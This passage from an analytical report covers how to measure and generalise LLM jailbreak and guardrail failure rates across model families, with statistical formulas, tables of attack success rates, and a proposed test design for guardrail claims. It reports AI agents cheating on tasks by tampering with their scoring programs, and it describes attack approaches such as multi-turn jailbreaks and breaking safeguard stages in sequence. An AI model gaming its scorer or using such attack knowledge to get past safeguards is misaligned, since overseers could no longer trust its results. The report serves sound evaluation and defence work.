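N × μ(1 − μ) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3, and the company will almost never see more than 20 failures. If ρ is assumed to be 0.5, the standard deviation is about 70. This would happen, for example, if 2% of inputs made each copy fail about half the time and all other inputs caused no failures. About 500 copies would then fail together on two occasions out of 100, and none would fail on the other 98.

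The number of copies that receive the same input matters as much as ρ. In each row below, 1,000 copies fail on 1% of inputs on average and ρ is 0.5.

| How the company assigns inputs | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A different input for every copy | 10 | 3 |
| 50 inputs, each sent to 20 copies | 10 | 10 |
| One input for all copies | 10 | 70 |

A red team that reports a failure rate of 1% has the expected number of failures right in every row. But a company that plans for 10 failures, give or take a few, will be unprepared for 500. Adding copies doesn't help, because correlated failures don't average out. The standard deviation would be 1% of the expected number of failures with a million independent copies, but still seven times the expected number with a million copies on one input and a ρ of 0.5.

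Using two model families reduces the variation, though perhaps by less than the company hopes. Suppose 500 copies run on each of two models, each with a failure rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.5. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the standard deviation falls from 70 with one model to 50. If φ between the two models is 0.25, it falls only to 61. The company will also see incidents more often, because an input that breaks either model now causes some failures.

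### Predicting the rate for an untested family

None of these calculations covers a model that nobody has tested. To predict how often such a model will fail, we need to know how much failure rates differ between families. Statisticians usually measure such differences in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a failure rate near 1% has much more room to rise than to fall. A rate of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6.

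If families' log-odds of failure follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the tested family and a new one has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because both families can differ from the average. In 95% of cases, the new family's log-odds will be within 2.77 of the tested family's, so its odds of failure will be between about one-sixteenth and 16 times the tested family's.

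| Assumed spread between families (log-odds) | 95% range for a new family if the tested one fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% to 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.06% to 14% |
| 2 | 0.004% to 72% |

These ranges leave out the error in the 1% itself, so running more prompts would not narrow them. Rates in the Gray Swan competition ran from 0.5% to 8.5%, which would fit inside the middle range.

The new family is equally likely to be above or below 1%. But with a spread of 1, its expected failure rate is about 2.4%, because the high values are much further from 1% than the low ones. In that limited sense, the critics are right that a single-family figure understates the risk elsewhere. This result assumes that the tested family was picked at random, which is seldom true. Other families will probably do worse than this calculation predicts if a company publishes results only for its best-defended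 model, and better if the red team chose its target because it looked weak.

How far a single-family number can mislead depends on how much families vary, and one family gives no estimate of that variation, just as one person's height gives no estimate of how much people's heights vary. A hierarchical model doesn't solve this, because if all the data come from one family, its estimate of the variation between families will be whatever the prior assumed. Even within a tightly controlled experiment, one model can be a poor guide. Chang and colleagues found that single-model comparisons favoured the worse data recipe 23.4% of the time. A tester therefore needs more than one family, though how many is a separate question.

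### How widely released models differ

Comparisons of released models give some idea of the real spread. For the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers. They ran 2,006 single-turn prompts on each model, in which the attacker sends only one message, and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can respond to refusals and try again.

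| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |

Across all 15 models, the multi-turn rates have a standard deviation of about 1.2 in log-odds. The average log-odds for the five developers have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The assumed spread of 1 is therefore not excessive, though five developers are too few to measure it well, and families might differ more or less at failure rates near 1%.

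The spread within a family is a poor substitute for the spread between families. The five Claude models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 16%, a standard deviation of only about 0.15 in log-odds. If families differed by that little, a new family would be predicted to fail between 0.7% and 1.5% of the time when the tested one fails 1% of the time. Other families varied more. Amazon's three Nova models ranged from 8% to 31%, and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 had about half the rate of the full model.

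A single setting can matter as much as a change of developer. Turning on reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. The odds of a successful attack fell by a factor of nearly ten (2.3 in log-odds). Cisco knows of no public benchmark or developer documentation that records an effect of this size. So even a claim about one model may not hold if the customer uses a different setting from the red team.

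The type of attack can also change which of two models looks safer. GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Nova 2 Lite on single-turn prompts but clearly less safe on multi-turn attacks. A tester therefore can't measure the gap between two families once and use it to adjust every later result.

Conley and Chang's error bars are probably too narrow for the multi-turn attacks. Their formula assumes independent tests, but the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 attacks each. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives 11.2% plus or minus 2.9 points. If attacks from the same conversation had an intraclass correlation of 0.6, which is again an assumption, the margin would be 5.2 points. That would make the ranking of the more robust models less certain, but it would not explain the difference between 11% and 88%.

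The prompts are not typical of real use either, because Conley and Chang deliberately included ones with high success rates. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might have. Cisco sells a product that defends AI systems against such attacks. The differences between models may still be real, but the rates don't estimate how often customers will see a failure.

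### Two Google models that cheat at very different rates

Gray Swan, which ran the agent-hijacking competition, also launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests, in December 2026. One test gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, averaged over 25 scenarios. The odds of cheating differ by a factor of about 19, although the models share a developer and a family name. They come from different generations, so they may have little else in common.

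The gap is too large to be noise, but smaller gaps in the same test could be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for that rate. This is about as wide as the interval from 140 independent runs would be. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside it.

Cisco's figures and Gray Swan's cheating rates measure different things, so pooling them into one estimate of how much families vary would be a mistake. Cisco's attackers try to make a model break its rules, while nobody is attacking the agents in Gray Swan's cheating test. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions could hijack agents, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken the first seven places in the cheating test. Any estimate of the spread between families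 has to use data on the kind of failure that the claim is about.

### Where testing one family is enough

The failure rate of other families may not matter to a company that uses one model with fixed settings. The company needs to know how often its deployed checkpoint will fail, and testing that checkpoint is the right way to find out. Spreading the same number of prompts over many families would make the estimate less precise. If the company tries 2,000 independent prompts on its own model and sees no failures, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.15%. If it divides those prompts equally among 20 families, it tests its own model on only 100, and the bound rises to 3% even if it again sees no failures.

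A red team that concentrates on one model also has time to adapt its attacks to that model. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science makes a similar point about tests of ability. Graders should score every model the same way, but a prompt poorly suited to a model is weak evidence of what it can do. By the same reasoning, a red team that uses one fixed list of attacks on 20 families may underestimate each family's failure rate. A careful test of one model can be better evidence about that model than a broad comparison that includes it.

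Selecting prompts that worked on one model can also make a single-family figure too high for other families. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, ρ for A is 0.6, and φ between the two models is 0.4 (all assumed values). A red team runs the whole pool once on A and keeps only the prompts that worked. When it runs this shorter list again, A will fail about 64% of the time and B about 46%, so A looks worse than B although the two are equally safe on the original pool. A customer who applies A's published 64% to B will overestimate B's failure rate even on the selected prompts, and by a factor of more than six on the original pool.

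## What must a cross-model test show before a guardrail claim is generalised?

A company that sells a guardrail to customers with many different models is making a broader claim than a company that uses one model and can test its guardrail on that model. The seller should start by writing its claim out in full.

Part of the form comes from Chouldechova and colleagues. In their framework, an attack success rate estimates a probability, which has no definite meaning until the tester specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, and what conditions they work under, such as their resources and whether they can practise on the target itself. The tester must also say how the results of many attempts combine into one result per goal. A guardrail claim needs the guardrail's settings and its cost as well, because a guardrail that blocks everything stops every attack. A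 complete claim might read:

> When this version of the guardrail, at this threshold, protects these models with these settings, attackers with this knowledge and this number of tries can get a harmful response to at most 5% of requests like these, according to this grader. In the same setup, the guardrail refuses at most 3% of harmless requests like these.

The threshold is the score above which a classifier blocks a message. Lowering it stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. If the claim doesn't specify a single threshold, a seller can quote the failure rate from a strict setting and the false refusals from a lenient one. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) counted both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as guardrail violations.

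A fixed threshold does not guarantee every customer the same rate of false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their text filters and probes to block 1% of a collection of 805 ordinary instructions, but the rate differed on other collections of harmless prompts. A customer therefore has to measure false refusals on messages like its own.

### From "this" to "any"

A seller can broaden the claim by replacing a "this" with an "any", and each replacement calls for more evidence.

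| What the claim covers | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These prompts on this checkpoint | Repeated runs of the same prompts |
| Any request of this kind | Many requests of that kind, with closely related ones counted as a group |
| Any attacker with this budget | New attacks of several types, by attackers who know about the guardrail |
| Any checkpoint from this pretraining run | Several checkpoints with different post-training |
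| Any model in this family | Several pretraining runs |
| Any family | Many unrelated families, some held back until the end, and a reason why the guardrail should work on the rest |

A guardrail might stop one type of attack on every model and another type on only one, so a broad claim requires testing each type on each model. For three types of attack and ten models, that means thirty tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a guardrail's strength is specific to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and protected model.

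A guardrail claim is hardest to extend to "any attacker", because testers have no list of future attackers to sample from. Even if one search finds no way through the guardrail, another may. The claim should therefore always state the attackers' budget and knowledge.

### Designing the test

Before testing, the tester writes down the claim, the limits and the method of analysis. Otherwise, the tester can pick whichever grader or definition of failure gives the best result. Chang and colleagues did this in their study of pretraining runs, fixing each prediction and the rule for judging it before running the experiment.

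The protected models should differ in ancestry as well as brand, since models from two companies can share weights or training data. If a family has several pretraining runs available, the test should include more than one. At least one model should be easy to break, because a useless guardrail looks as good as an effective one when the model it protects refuses nearly everything. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the weakly defended Vicuna as their main model because testers can measure correlated failures only if the defences sometimes fail.

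The tester then reserves some whole model families for the final test, so nobody uses them beforehand to train the guardrail, choose its threshold or develop attacks. Holding back a few prompts or a sibling checkpoint is not enough, because models in the same family can share weaknesses. The tester should also remove any prompts that the guardrail saw in training. The safety data for Chang and colleagues' models included some public jailbreaks, so they checked for matching eight-token sequences and dropped the affected prompts.

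For the remaining families, the tester attacks each model without the guardrail to see how much it refuses on its own. The tester then adds the guardrail and replays every attack on every model several times. Attacks that failed on the model they came from are included, because keeping only the successes would make that model look worse than the others. An attack may also succeed partly by luck. Chang and colleagues used half of a model's responses to choose the prompts that worked best on it, then scored those prompts on the other half.

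Replaying every attack on every model gives a result for each prompt on each system, so the tester can count joint failures directly. But replays measure only how well old attacks work on new targets. The tester also needs to run new attacks on each protected model with its guardrail, using the same budget for each, and on the whole stack if there are several guardrails. Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted their attacks to the defence they faced, and identified the one defence for which this took too many resources. They also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a series of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another. Testers should therefore report what attackers could learn about the individual stages. They should also report results for at least two types of attack, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through far more requests under one search than under the other.

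The graders should come from developers outside the tested families. People who don't know which model wrote a response should check the grades on a sample of each model's responses, because a grader can be accurate on one model and poor on another. Human labels need checking too, since the two people who labelled responses for Chang and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.65 on whether a response was a refusal.

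Finally, the tester freezes the guardrail, threshold and graders, and runs the whole procedure on the held-out families. If the guardrail fails there and its developer repairs it, those families become development data, and the next test needs new ones. Throughout, the tester logs all settings and the model name returned with each response, because a provider can substitute another version without warning, as happened to Yang.

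### Reading an invented result

Suppose a seller tests the claim above, which limits failures to 5% and false refusals to 3%. Attackers get 200 tries at each of 400 harmful requests on every model. The tester also sends 1,000 harmless requests and counts those the model would have answered without the guardrail. Models A1 and A2 come from two pretraining runs in one family. The seller held back models D and E until the end. "All attacks" means replays and new attacks together.

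| Model | Requests broken, no guardrail | With guardrail, replays only | With guardrail, all attacks | Failure rate (95% upper bound) | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 240 | 4 | 8 | 2.0% (3.6%) | 1.4% |
| A2 | 232 | 5 | 9 | 2.3% (3.9%) | 1.5% |
| B | 120 | 2 | 6 | 1.5% (2.9%) | 1.2% |
| C | 60 | 1 | 4 | 1.0% (2.3%) | 4.1% |
| D (held out) | 200 | 3 | 10 | 2.5% (4.2%) | 1.6% |
| E (held out) | 280 | 6 | 34 | 8.5% (11.2%) | 1.5% |

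The results support the full claim for A1, A2, B and D. C meets the limit for failures but not the limit for false refusals. E fails, so the seller can't claim that the guardrail works on every family. If the tester had only replayed attacks from other models, E would have passed with a failure rate of 1.5%.

The average failure rate over the five families is 3.1%, which is below the limit, but this average doesn't help a customer who uses E. C looks safest mostly because the model itself refuses more, so its low failure rate doesn't mean that the guardrail works best there. Without the guardrail, attackers succeeded on only 60 requests on C. With it, they still succeeded on 4, or one for every 15 that had succeeded without it, compared with one for every 30 on A1.

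The tester should also report how the failures overlap. Suppose five of the six requests that broke B also broke A1. The two models then fail together on 1.25% of requests, compared with 0.03% expected by chance, so a company that switches to B when A1 fails would gain little. If attackers also broke all six models on three requests, the all-fail rate is 0.75%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 2.2%. These figures count a request as a shared failure even if a different prompt broke each model. The replays measure how often a single prompt works on several models, which matters more if one malicious email or web page could reach them all.

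### Acceptance criteria

To claim that the guardrail works on any family, a seller could reasonably have to meet five conditions:

1. The upper bound on the failure rate is below the limit in every tested family, including those held out.
2. The upper bound on false refusals is below its own limit in every family.
3. The average failure rate appears in the report, but a good average can't make up for a family that fails.
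4. The joint failure rates for models that customers use together, and the all-fail rate, have upper bounds below limits that the tester set in advance.
5. The prediction interval for a new family lies below the failure limit.

The prediction interval estimates where the next family's failure rate will fall. If the tester has results from k families, and their log-odds of failure have mean m and standard deviation s, the interval in log-odds is

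m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and is about 2.78 for a 95% interval from five families. For the invented results, counting A1 and A2 as one family, this gives a range from 0.2% to 23%.

Suppose the seller had never tested E. The other four families all met the failure limit, but their prediction interval would still run from 0.4% to 6.9%, so the seller could not promise that a new family's failure rate would be below 5%. E's rate of 8.5% is above that range. The formula assumes that the families' log-odds follow a bell curve and that the next family will resemble the tested ones, and four results can't confirm either assumption.

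Strict criteria also reject good guardrails if the test is small. With 400 independent requests, a model passes the 5% limit if attacks succeed on no more than 12. A model with a true failure rate of 2.5%, half the limit, would pass about 79% of the time, and five families with that rate would all pass only about 31% of the time. Increasing the test to 1,600 requests per family would make all five almost certain to pass without relaxing the limit.

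### How far counting families can go

Now suppose that the guardrail passes on every family in the test. The tester can calculate how many other families might still fail. If 45% of all families would fail, a randomly chosen family passes with probability 0.55, and five in a row pass with probability 0.55^5, which is about 5%. Five passes out of five therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that the guardrail would fail on up to 45% of families. In general, after n passes and no failures, the upper bound on the share of families that would fail is

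1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Families tested, all passing | Share of families that might still fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

To claim with 95% confidence that a guardrail works in at least 90% of families, a test needs 29 families, all of which pass. Raising the claim to 95% of families takes 59. If one family is allowed to fail, the numbers rise to 46 and 93. The same arithmetic applies to pretraining runs within a family, so the passes for A1 and A2 are weak evidence about a third run.

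The calculation also assumes that the tester picks families at random and that their results are independent. But the tester can't sample families that don't exist yet, and ten families that learned partly from one another's outputs may provide less evidence than ten independent ones. There may also be too few independent families to test. The chairs who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the obligations for the most advanced models. Smaller developers would add to that number, but many build on other companies' models.

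### Arguments from mechanism

A claim that a guardrail works for every model family therefore also needs an argument that its success doesn't depend on which model it protects. This argument is much stronger for some guardrails than for others.

The best candidates for generalisation are guardrails that limit what a system can do. Suppose a payment service rejects every transfer above €100 unless a person approves it. The limit works the same way whichever model requests the transfer, provided that the model has no other way to move money and can't fake the approval. A tester can check the service directly, without sampling model families. Rules that search for dangerous patterns give much less assurance, because they allow anything their writers didn't think of. The rules in Yang's study missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one collection.

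There is a partial argument for generalising a claim about a classifier that reads only the prompt, because the classifier gives the same verdict on the same text whichever model it protects. But attackers may send a new model different prompts, and a more capable model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the classifier can't.

Probes have to be fitted to each model, so a general claim about them is a claim about the fitting procedure. Success on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the procedure works. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it blocked none of the attack prompts on Vicuna. The attacks had shifted its readings into the harmless range. Another probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at detecting harm, so it had probably learned differences in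 style or subject.

Some guardrails rely on the protected model's own refusals. One adds an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and another takes a vote among the model's responses to garbled copies of the prompt. There is no general argument that such guardrails work across models, so a seller has to test them on every model.

When a guardrail claim rests on an argument from mechanism, the purpose of the test is to check the argument's assumption. For the payment limit, testers would look for another way to move the money. For the prompt classifier, they would look for requests that the protected model understands and the classifier doesn't. They can do this on a few models that are most likely to break the assumption, such as the most capable ones. A few passes on such models can be better evidence than many passes on models that don't test the assumption.

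### When a new checkpoint needs a retest

Even a narrow claim expires when the protected model changes. The size of the retest should depend on what has changed:

| Change | Suggested retest |
|---|---|
| New post-training on the same pretraining run | Replay the stored attacks and harmless requests, and run a shorter search for new attacks |
| New pretraining run, or unknown ancestry | Run the full test, as for a new model |
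| New tools, instructions or reasoning setting | Search for new attacks in the new configuration |
| New guardrail version or threshold | Retest every model that the claim covers |
| New type of attack | Try that type on every model that the claim covers |

The distinction between the top two rows rests mainly on Chang and colleagues' experiment, in which a new pretraining run changed the pattern of failures far more than repeated post-training did. Stored attacks are therefore a much better guide to how a checkpoint from the same pretraining run will fail than to how one from a new run will.

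They are not a complete guide, because real updates change more than the order of the training examples. Although Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B chat both descend from Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that voting among garbled copies reduced successful attacks on Vicuna but not on Llama 2 chat. Different post-training was apparently enough to change whether the guardrail helped. The shorter search for new attacks is meant to catch such changes. The tester should run the full test if that search finds clearly more failures than before, or if the replay results differ from the old ones by more than two tests of the old checkpoint would differ from each other.

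The European Commission's code has a similar list of triggers. Developers who sign it commit to updating their risk report if they have reason to think that a change has materially undermined its conclusions. Examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power during use, and serious incidents involving a similar model. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold, which would be a good requirement for guardrail sellers too. The main weakness is that the developer makes the first judgement about which changes are material.

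### What current rules ask for

The same code has an explicit rule for extending evidence from one model to another. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, under three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.
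3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safety measures that would materially increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk, and the developer can skip some reporting. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

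This rule is sensible for judging total risk, because a less capable model can do less harm even if it is easier to jailbreak, but it is poor for judging whether a guardrail will hold. In the Gray Swan competition, capability was at most weakly related to resistance to attack. Chang and colleagues' models had different weak points even when trained on the same data with the same method. A developer can meet all three conditions without replaying any attacks on the new model.

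The rule also works mostly within one developer's products. The developer must know the reference model well, and under the code it is presumed to know all of its own models well. To use a competitor's model, it would need the competitor's weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment. A model on the market before the code appeared can serve as a reference without a full assessment if there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

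The code requires developers to test their safety measures against attackers at least as skilled as those they expect, and to consider how likely the measures are to become less effective. For most risks, it gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for an evaluation. But the code applies to developers of the most advanced models, not to companies that sell guardrails for other people's models, so it has no rule on how many model families a guardrail test should cover.

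American guidance has focused on other questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers only automated benchmarks. Guidance on other kinds of evaluation is to follow. A NIST statistical report from February explains how to generalise from tested questions to similar ones, but not from tested models to untested ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published in November 2026, is a request for comments on a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't.

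Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes two sources of variation that the January draft covers, the random sampling of responses and the choice of test items. A claim about untested models would also have to account for a third source, the choice of model. The Princeton researchers support the draft's advice to qualify claims, and recommend that evaluators run every task several times and report worst-case results as well as averages. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that the draft lacks guidance on when to repeat an evaluation.

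The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) excludes even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Published experiments also fall well short of the design above. Alotaibi and Ahmed's is one of the most careful tests of the same guardrails on more than one model, but both its models descend from Llama 2, so it covers only one line of ancestry. The survey *SoK* compared guardrails on Vicuna 13B and Llama 3, which are also related. These experiments showed that a guardrail's strength changes with the model, but they can't show that a guardrail works on every family.

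### Cost and adaptive attackers

The full test may be too expensive to run. In the invented example, making 200 tries at each of 400 requests on six models takes 480,000 attempts, not counting attacks on the unguarded models. Covering 29 families would take about 2.3 million. The Gray Swan competition, with 464 participants, produced 271,588. Automated attacks are much cheaper than human ones, but they may miss what skilled people would find, and people still have to check a sample of the grades.

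Testers can save a lot of work by replaying existing attack prompts before searching for new ones. Suppose each search in the example produces one final prompt per request. Replaying those 2,400 prompts five times on each of the six models takes 72,000 responses. If the replays alone push the failure rate over the limit, the tester can stop. Good replay results justify only moving on to new attacks, as family E showed. Companies could also share attack collections and testing systems, which the EU code encourages.

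For a customer who uses one model, a narrower claim is the better way to save money, since testing that model takes only 80,000 attempts. A seller who can't afford the broad test still lacks the evidence for a broad claim, but it can list the models it tested and leave customers to test the others.

Another objection is that attackers will adapt to whatever the test covered, so passing it proves little. This objection is strong against tests that only replay old attacks, but weaker against tests in which the testers know the guardrail and adapt their attacks to each model. Those tests include some of the adaptation, though only what the testers thought of within their budget.

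A measured failure rate is closer to a minimum than to a guarantee, because better attackers would do at least as well. It can still help a customer choose between two guardrails that faced the same attackers, or reject one that fails against attackers with a modest budget. CAISI describes AI security evaluation as a continuously moving target, because real attackers keep developing techniques for particular models and defences. A guardrail claim should therefore include the date of its last test with new attacks, and customers should give the claim less weight as that test gets older.
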